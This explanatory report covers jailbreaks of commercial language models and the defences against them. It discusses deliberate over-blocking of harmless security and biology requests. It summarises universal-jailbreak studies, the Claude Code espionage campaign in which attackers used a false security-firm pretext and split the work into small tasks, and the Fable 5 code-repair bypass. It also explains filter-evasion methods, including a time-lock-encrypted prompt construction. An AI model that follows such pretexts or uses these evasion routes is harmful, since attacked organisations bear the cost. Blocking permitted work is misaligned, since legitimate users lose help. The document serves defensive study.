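If the true harmful compliance rate is 35%, as in the example, the judge would report 0.35 × 0.764 + 0.65 × 0.023, or about 28%. If the true rate is 1%, it would report about 3%, because most of the answers it flags would be false alarms. The same judge can therefore understate how often attacks work on a weak model and overstate it for a strong one. In a sample of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, the staff found no real successes, but the judge flagged two.

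The 89.0% agreement rate is probably a little too high. It was 86% before the staff reviewed the 84 answers on which they and the judge had disagreed a second time, blind, and changed 18 of their labels. They didn't revise any labels on which they and the judge had agreed, so the review could only raise the rate.

The labellers were experts in jailbreaking, not in chemistry or biology. They required answers to be detailed enough for a specialist to check their accuracy, but no specialist checked them. FAR.AI's success rates are therefore comparable to the 35% in the example, not the 20%. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, and more recent work in which this loss disappeared as models became more capable.

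### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading commercial models. Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. They counted a technique as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

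The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,500 combinations of them on every model. They assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then 24, then all 72, and dropped it if it failed on more than half of the requests at either of the first two stages. This saved money and lost few good candidates, because a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the eight-request screen.

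| Model | Plain requests answered (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Grok and Gemini refused nearly all of the plain, undisguised requests, even though a request counted as answered if the model complied once in ten tries. But 77% of the expert's combinations for Grok and 46% of those for Gemini were universal jailbreaks. When the researchers asked each model to classify the plain requests, the models labelled all of them harmful, except for one that Grok labelled safe. A blocked question counted as a harmful label. These labels don't show that the models still recognised the harm once it was disguised.

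FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two searches together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Each jailbreak is a distinct combination of techniques, but many share some of the same techniques, so the totals don't represent hundreds of separate weaknesses.

### What the dollar figures mean

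The $58 for Grok is the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so all 63 cost about $3,650. The $58 figure applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's collection of techniques and its software.

Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and tests candidates in turn. The estimates discount near-duplicates and include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. Outside biology, they range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. If the attacker skips the cheap first screen, they rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what is assumed about the attacker.

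The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations produce no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and FAR.AI converted that rate into a minimum expected cost. The real cost could be much higher, or the pool might contain no successful combinations. The estimate also covers only this kind of random search, so someone with a better method might spend far less.

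FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes beyond the data on one point. It says the $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. But a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and the technical report lists none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives $24 as the cost in Grok's weakest domain, cyber, although by the estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed.

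### How much of this comes from scenarios?

The techniques include role play and stories, but also false claims of authority, document formats and encodings. Timm and colleagues calculated how much each technique changed the success rate by comparing random combinations with and without it, but their public charts leave the techniques unnamed because they withheld details that might help attackers. They do not report what share of the effect came from framing or personas, so none of the figures in the table is a success rate for scenario camouflage alone.

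The choice of requests also limits what the comparison shows about pretexts. For half of the collection, the researchers wanted requests that would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, so they avoided any that would become dual-use if someone removed the stated bad intention. A false professional reason is most believable for dual-use help, so FAR.AI mostly tested cases in which a pretext should have made no difference.

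### Where the safeguards held

Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, even for Grok and Gemini. Biology also had the highest rate of plain requests blocked before the model generated anything, at least 97% for Gemini and about 80% for Grok. Gemini's service blocked almost none in the other domains. This suggests that filters outside the model explain much of the difference between biology and the other domains.

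Another possible explanation is that the judge missed a third of the real successes in biology. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score only about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge confirmed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, an earlier version. But because of these misses, the comparison probably undercounts universal jailbreaks for the weaker models, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

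Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Fable 5 before the model answered. OpenAI's service blocked most plain biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol this way, but few in the other domains. Plain requests in those domains still failed, probably because the model refused them or later checks stopped them.

FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *Fortress* avoids this by pairing every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reporting over-refusal separately. FAR.AI's lack of harmless requests matters especially for Fable 5, because Anthropic has said that its cyber filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless.

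The comparison also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model can't be jailbroken. On 3 August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) reported that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation that had found none days earlier.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. According to iAfrica, the tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

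Greater capability doesn't seem to make models resistant to jailbreaks. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests in which every system eventually failed, although the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes this improvement to engineering work on the safeguards. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

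### A pretext in a real attack

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign it had detected in September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and sometimes succeeded.

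According to Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and that they were using it for defensive testing. This combines a persona with a pretext, and Claude couldn't confirm from the message alone that the systems' owners had agreed to any testing.

The attackers also split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and gave Claude little of the context, so we can't tell from Anthropic's account how much the pretext contributed. The account doesn't include a comparison with requests made without the pretext, or how many requests Claude refused.

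This case does show that a disguised request can do much more harm when the model can take actions. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, according to a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In a chat, a successful pretext produces text that someone still has to use, whereas here it led to intrusions. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. By that standard, an ordinary pretext contributed to a serious incident.

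### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model is a version of its more restricted Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

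The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. This report is separate from the screenshots that Pliny the Liberator published the same month. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review the report (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), quoting her account, reports that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

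On this account, the jailbreak did not use a scenario, since it contained no role, story or invented reason for asking. It most resembles the change of product described earlier, because the researchers asked for repaired code instead of a list of flaws. But a repair, unlike a story, can't leave out the sensitive part, because it reveals what was wrong with the code. An honest programmer and an attacker could send the same request and receive the same answer.

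The dispute over severity is mainly about what an attacker would have gained. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as a narrow jailbreak that had been used to identify a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that, in one case, the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

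Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. She argued that asking a model to find, repair and test flaws is everyday defensive work, although Fortune notes that she accepted the results might also help attackers. Willison records that she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a more serious account, in which researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. By its account, the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the problem immediately and disable access. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive met White House officials shortly before the order. Anthropic says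 the order gave no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the strongest public evidence on this question, and it supports the view that the Amazon results gave attackers little they couldn't already get. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and Moussouris saw the report because the company shared it with her. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, not whether the same approach could have revealed vulnerabilities that weaker models would miss, which is a more important question for a model as capable as Fable 5.

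Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

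Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with it than with existing tools, and breadth is how many distinct offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The reviewers add the four scores and convert the total into a level. They can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they assign CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

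The draft's appendix illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the flaw.

Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak's capability gain is high because it gives the attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so the reviewers go on to score the other three criteria. They might then raise the result, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

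Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today. The model gives the same answer, but every vulnerability scanner can already detect Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak receives CJS-0 and reviewers don't need to score anything else.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example that the draft rates CJS-4, at the top of the scale. It is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Scenario camouflage would often score highly on ease of weaponisation and discoverability, since it needs only ordinary language and many examples are public. Its overall level would therefore depend mostly on what the model provides once the disguise works and how many kinds of request it works for.

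In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two strikingly alike. The Forum's version scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and groups the criteria into severity and likelihood, which together determine a rating from low to critical.

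| Criterion | Anthropic's draft | Forum: score of 0 | Forum: score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attack capabilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | How many targets, tasks or attack types it covers | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
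| Ease of weaponisation or deployment | How little effort a working attack takes | Needs continual guidance from a skilled person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful and that developers should handle it through their normal policies. It invited comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then. Both systems cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither can rate a story that extracts instructions for a chemical weapon.

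A shared scale also doesn't settle who should do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft but object that developers currently grade reports about their own models, often with unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down what they find. They want an independent organisation to grade the reports instead. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in the outcome, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

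The moving baseline keeps reviewers from treating old knowledge as a new danger, but it also makes a jailbreak of one model look less severe when another model offers the same help. In the June dispute, Anthropic cited what other models could do as evidence that the jailbreak of its own model was minor. If every developer could make that argument, each jailbreak might receive a low rating while the capability remained easy to get. Timm and colleagues instead see weak competitors as a reason for every developer to meet a minimum standard, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try another service.

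## Why can't a filter read intent from the request?

An intent-based filter can fail for three reasons. It may misread the text, in which case a better filter would help. It may see only a fragment of the conversation, in which case it needs more data. Or the text may not show the sender's intent, because a defender and an attacker can send identical words. No filter that reads only the request can tell the two apart in that case.

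### From word lists to models that judge intent

The simplest input filter compares a request with a list of forbidden words or patterns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on developers' practices, notes that such tools are fast and consistent but can miss problems that depend on context. A disguise can avoid the listed words by rewriting the request. If it only adds text around the request, as the professional wrappers in the role-play experiments do, a list that catches the plain request still catches the disguised one. But novelists, journalists and teachers use the same words, so the operator has to block their requests too or shorten the list.

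A trained classifier is more flexible. Developers take a language model and train it further on labelled examples until it gives each request x a score s(x), say from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the filter blocks the request when

$$s(x) \ge \tau$$

Google's ShieldGemma (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) are classifiers that learn from examples. A disguise can therefore defeat them the same way it defeats safety training, by making a harmful request unlike the harmful examples they learned from. A research pretext also makes the request resemble the harmless examples.

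Developers can respond by writing better examples. Anthropic generates training data from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own tests, so many of the original blocks were avoidable. The figure doesn't measure how well the new classifier resists disguised requests. Anthropic says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

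A probe is a small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text. It takes little compute to run, and according to the Frontier Model Forum it can potentially detect a problem even when the input looks harmless. The role-play experiments give some reason for optimism, because the activations at the request still differed between harmful and harmless requests even when the model went on to comply. Persuasive rewrites are harder to catch because some of them also lowered the harmfulness score, and a probe relying on the same signal would miss those too. Developers also generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model.

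Finally, an operator can ask a language model whether the request is harmful or what the user wants. This comes closest to reading intent, and the operator can change the policy by editing the instructions. But the judging model reads the same story as the model it protects, so the same framing may mislead both. In the Italian challenge, even a judge as capable as GPT-5 missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks when it had no help. Smaller judges cost less but may be less accurate. Some defences, such as FrameShield, try to separate the goal from its framing before judging it.

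### When the filter has only part of the conversation

A filter that checks each message separately can't recognise a plan that only becomes visible across several messages. Someone might ask how a type of network device is configured, then how administrators usually log in to it, then why a script fails to connect. An engineer could ask all three questions in the course of normal work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can get around prompted classifiers by spreading a harmful task across accounts, or by splitting it into innocent-looking steps, as the attackers in the Claude Code espionage campaign did.

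Giving the filter the whole conversation deals with tasks split within one chat, but not with a user who opens a new chat for each step. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a developer can't detect it by analysing each interaction and then immediately discarding the data.

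A filter could miss the attack without misreading any message, because each question is harmless by itself.

### When the words are identical

Suppose a hospital's security tester and a criminal send the same message, asking for help getting past a program's login page and claiming to have permission to test the system. A filter that reads only the message must treat them alike, since its input is identical.

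Bayes' rule shows what the text can contribute. If M means that the sender is malicious and H that the sender is honest, then after reading a request x the odds of malice are

$$\frac{P(M\mid x)}{P(H\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid M)}{P(x\mid H)}\cdot\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}$$

The last fraction is the odds that the user is malicious before the filter reads the request. The fraction before it compares how likely malicious and honest users are to send these exact words. If both are equally likely to send them, that fraction is 1 and reading the request doesn't change the odds.

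If honest testers usually mention their authorisation and attackers don't, the mention is useful evidence of intent. But once a filter starts accepting it, attackers have a reason to copy it, which means adding only one sentence to the request. As more attackers do this, the ratio of how often honest testers mention authorisation to how often attackers do moves towards 1, and the mention becomes weaker evidence.

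Both users openly want a way past the login page, and a filter might identify that goal perfectly. But they differ in what they will do with the answer and in whether the system's owner gave permission. The Amazon researchers' request for Fable 5 to fix some code raised the same problem, though it contained no story or false claim.

Biology has the same problem. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to use this ambiguity to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

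### How Fable 5's filters deal with ambiguity

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request. The table gives examples of each, from the descriptions Anthropic published after the model's return.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of physical systems, theft of data | Block for everyone |
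| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

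The categories describe tasks, so the classifier can apply them without knowing who is asking. The prohibited category covers tasks where Anthropic judges that an answer helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic blocks these requests even though defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection software.

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases of high-risk work differ in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A penetration tester breaks into a system in much the same way as a criminal, because the test is meant to imitate a real attack. Either of them can claim to be authorised, and nothing in the request can prove it, so Anthropic intends Fable 5's filters to block both people's requests.

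Even the distinction between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding depends on facts outside the request. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and the user and the filter may not know that in advance. Which flaws count as high-risk will also change as other models improve.

Anthropic then adds what it calls a safety margin, setting the threshold so that the classifiers block even requests that are probably harmless and pass only those that look very clearly safe. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate users but considered it a reasonable tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available.

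The margin offers some protection against disguises. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain request for malware scores 0.9 and a pretext lowers the score to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would still block it. A much weaker disguise would be enough for a request that was only just inside the margin. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported until then had reached only the margin or the ambiguous requests just beyond it.

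Blocking also does less harm if the user still gets some help. Anthropic says that a less capable model may answer most requests blocked on Fable 5, and that it intends the switch to be visible. A student may barely notice the difference, but a professional who chose Fable 5 for its extra ability no longer gets it.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

A filter that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of one million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be malicious.

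In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged requests that are really malicious is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Now suppose that attackers disguise their requests and detection falls to 60%.

| | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 40 |
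| Harmless requests flagged | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Malicious share of flagged requests | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Even with eight times as many malicious requests getting through, the total number of flags would fall only from about 5,095 to 5,060. A drop that small could easily happen by chance, so an operator who watched only the total would hardly notice it.

Sending every flag to a human reviewer wouldn't easily solve the problem. People may judge ambiguous cases better than software does, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, but reviewing 5,095 flags at five minutes each would take about 425 hours. Reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading harmless conversations, some of them private. If two messages are identical, a reviewer with no other information can't distinguish their intent any better than the classifier can.

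The overall false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless requests concern security, and all 5,000 false alarms fall among them. The filter would block half of the harmless security requests while its overall false-positive rate remained 0.5%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models, and this kind of concentration may be part of the reason.

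### What moving the threshold does

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. The next table extends the example to three thresholds for disguised requests, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests flagged | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.05% | 500 | 30 | 70 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 5,000 | 60 | 40 |
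| Low | 5% | 50,000 | 90 | 10 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from high to medium catches 30 more malicious requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 150 for each extra catch. Lowering it from medium to low catches another 30 but blocks 1,500 more harmless requests for each. The ratio gets worse because the remaining attacks look more like ordinary requests.

At the medium threshold, the filter blocks about 83 harmless requests for every malicious one, so blocking the whole flagged group makes sense only if answering one malicious request would do more damage than wrongly blocking 83 harmless ones. That is easily true of a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not of one that would produce an insulting poem. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for blocking nearly all biology requests at launch, since misuse could be catastrophic.

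Anthropic reduced false alarms in the biology update by retraining the classifier to separate harmless requests from dual-use ones more accurately. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once because it can improve the scores, which moving the threshold doesn't do. But two identical requests always get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

### What theory says about filters weaker than the model

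*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that some harmful prompts could escape every practical input filter. The paper considers a powerful model that its operator doesn't trust and a filter between the model and its users.

Ball and colleagues assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. They defend this assumption by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. They also assume that developers can send prompts to the model and observe its answers while training the filter, but that the deployed filter lacks full access to the model's internals. Finally, the filter must accept nearly all prompts from some innocent source that can produce many different prompts, since otherwise it could succeed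 by blocking everything.

The remaining assumption comes from cryptography. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its maker can create and solve quickly but that takes anyone else a long, fixed amount of computation. The best-known version asks for

$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number, t sets the difficulty, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The assumption is that many computers working together can't speed this up, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

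With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, squaring five times and keeping the remainder after division by 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The maker can use a shortcut because they know that 33 is 3 × 11. They divide the exponent, 2⁵ = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and keep the remainder, 12. They then calculate 2¹² = 4,096, which also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small, but if t is in the billions, it stays short while the repeated squaring becomes slow.

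In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted text looks random, so it can replace the random choices that the innocent source would make when producing a prompt. The resulting prompt looks ordinary, and no fast filter can distinguish it from an innocent one. The model recovers the encrypted text, solves the puzzle, which takes more time than the filter has, and answers the hidden request.

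So for any innocent source with enough variety, there is some model and some way of writing harmful prompts for it that together defeat every sufficiently fast external filter. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses. The attacks in these versions defeat much more powerful filters, but only if the model cooperates with malicious users. Another version covers filters that may edit the prompt, and it depends on watermarks that survive those edits.

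The theorem concerns what is possible and doesn't give a failure rate for any filter in use. Its model detects encrypted messages and follows the instructions in them, behaviour that Ball and colleagues acknowledge may be contrived. They argue that theoretical vulnerabilities have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which the attacker stole more than $60 million. That is a reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't make this weakness likely in a commercial chatbot.

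The theorem's prompts are quite unlike scenario camouflage because their harmful content is encrypted and the filter lacks the computing power to find it. When a request is hidden in a thriller scene or behind a false claim of authorisation, a person can usually read it easily, and a filter with little computing power may be able to as well. But when the tester and the criminal send the same sentence, no amount of computing power would show which of them had permission.

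Some deployed filters don't fit the assumptions either. A probe uses the model's own activations, so it isn't fully external. Operators can also run a check that uses little compute on every request and a much more capable one on the few it flags, although this helps only if the first check flags the right ones. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Their proof supports the narrower claim that an operator who knows a model only from its answers can't guarantee that a weaker input filter will catch everything.

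### Checking who is asking

If the text can't show who has permission, the developer can ask for evidence. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user, the available signs of trust and the level of access, as well as on the model. In April 2026, the company expanded its programme for verified defenders and offered the highest tiers a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. By August it had introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that thousands of defenders in about 2,000 approved organisations use Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme.

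Anthropic offers three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

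Applicants must supply the kind of evidence a pretext lacks. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

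With this information, a developer can give different answers to the same words. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The public gets Fable with its filters, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions.

Through verification, the developer learns who holds an account, but not what each request is for. An approved tester could still attack a system without its owner's consent, and the developer relies mostly on the organisation's word that each test is authorised. All three tiers therefore keep some prohibitions, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, though the last of these catches only people who state their intent. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block some permitted work.

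### Privacy, exclusion and impersonation

Identity checks require people to hand over sensitive information. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that when Anthropic checks a consumer's identity, it can store a scan of their ID, a photo or video, and a template of their facial geometry, depending on the method. Some jurisdictions treat these templates as biometric data.

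People who can't or won't identify themselves lose access. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the system to the checks that banks run on customers and points out that offensive security research can't come from an anonymous account. A researcher might have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fear of legal threats from a company whose product is flawed. Even independent researchers who identify themselves can get only Defense Access.

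Anthropic can also turn away organisations for reasons unrelated to their honesty. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. The company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI also restricts its most permissive models to customers it has vetted, although it says it doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

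Identity checks make impersonation harder, but an attacker can steal an account that has already passed one. Anthropic says some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. A verified account is also a more attractive target because it unlocks more. Defense Access already requires multi-factor authentication and new access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Neither identity checks nor these account controls stop a dishonest employee with legitimate access.

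### Monitoring an account over time

Monitoring several conversations together can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, matching the rate of malicious requests in the earlier example. If a user sends a request that attackers are twice as likely to send as honest users are, the chance that this user is an attacker rises to only about 1 in 5,000. But ten such requests, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The chance is then about 9%, which may justify a closer look, though it isn't proof.

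The true gain would be smaller because real requests aren't independent, since people working on one project tend to ask related questions. An honest penetration tester would also produce much the same pattern as an attacker. Monitoring therefore works better when the developer knows what kind of work to expect from the account.

It also requires someone to keep the data. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers who had used its models with no retention. Anthropic says the change didn't affect consumer plans, because it already kept their data. Many companies in regulated industries objected. Some handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which are subject to strict rules about who may read them.

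Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. This suits cases of stolen credentials, where the customer is a victim and wants to know, but it is less reassuring if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic said it would introduce the system in phases and aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn.

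OpenAI is testing a different arrangement, called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while keeping the company's promise not to retain the customer's data. How well this detects disguised requests will depend on how much evidence the signal can contain.

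Neither verification nor monitoring easily catches an attacker who spreads the work across accounts that appear unrelated. To connect the accounts, a developer needs payment details, identity documents or other information about the people behind them, so better monitoring tends to reduce privacy further. An attacker can also avoid both by running an open-weight model on their own machine.

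## What does checking the answer catch, and what does it miss?

An output filter checks whether the answer would help someone do harm, so it doesn't have to determine who is asking or why. Working instructions are just as usable when a character in a thriller recites them. The false reason or invented setting is mostly in the request, so a filter that checks only the answer may never receive it.

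This kind of filter is also harder to evade, because the attacker has to change the answer itself and not just the framing, which can make the answer worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for two attacks that scattered the request through a longer text and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score 25%. The loss depended on the attack, though, so a better disguise might reduce it.

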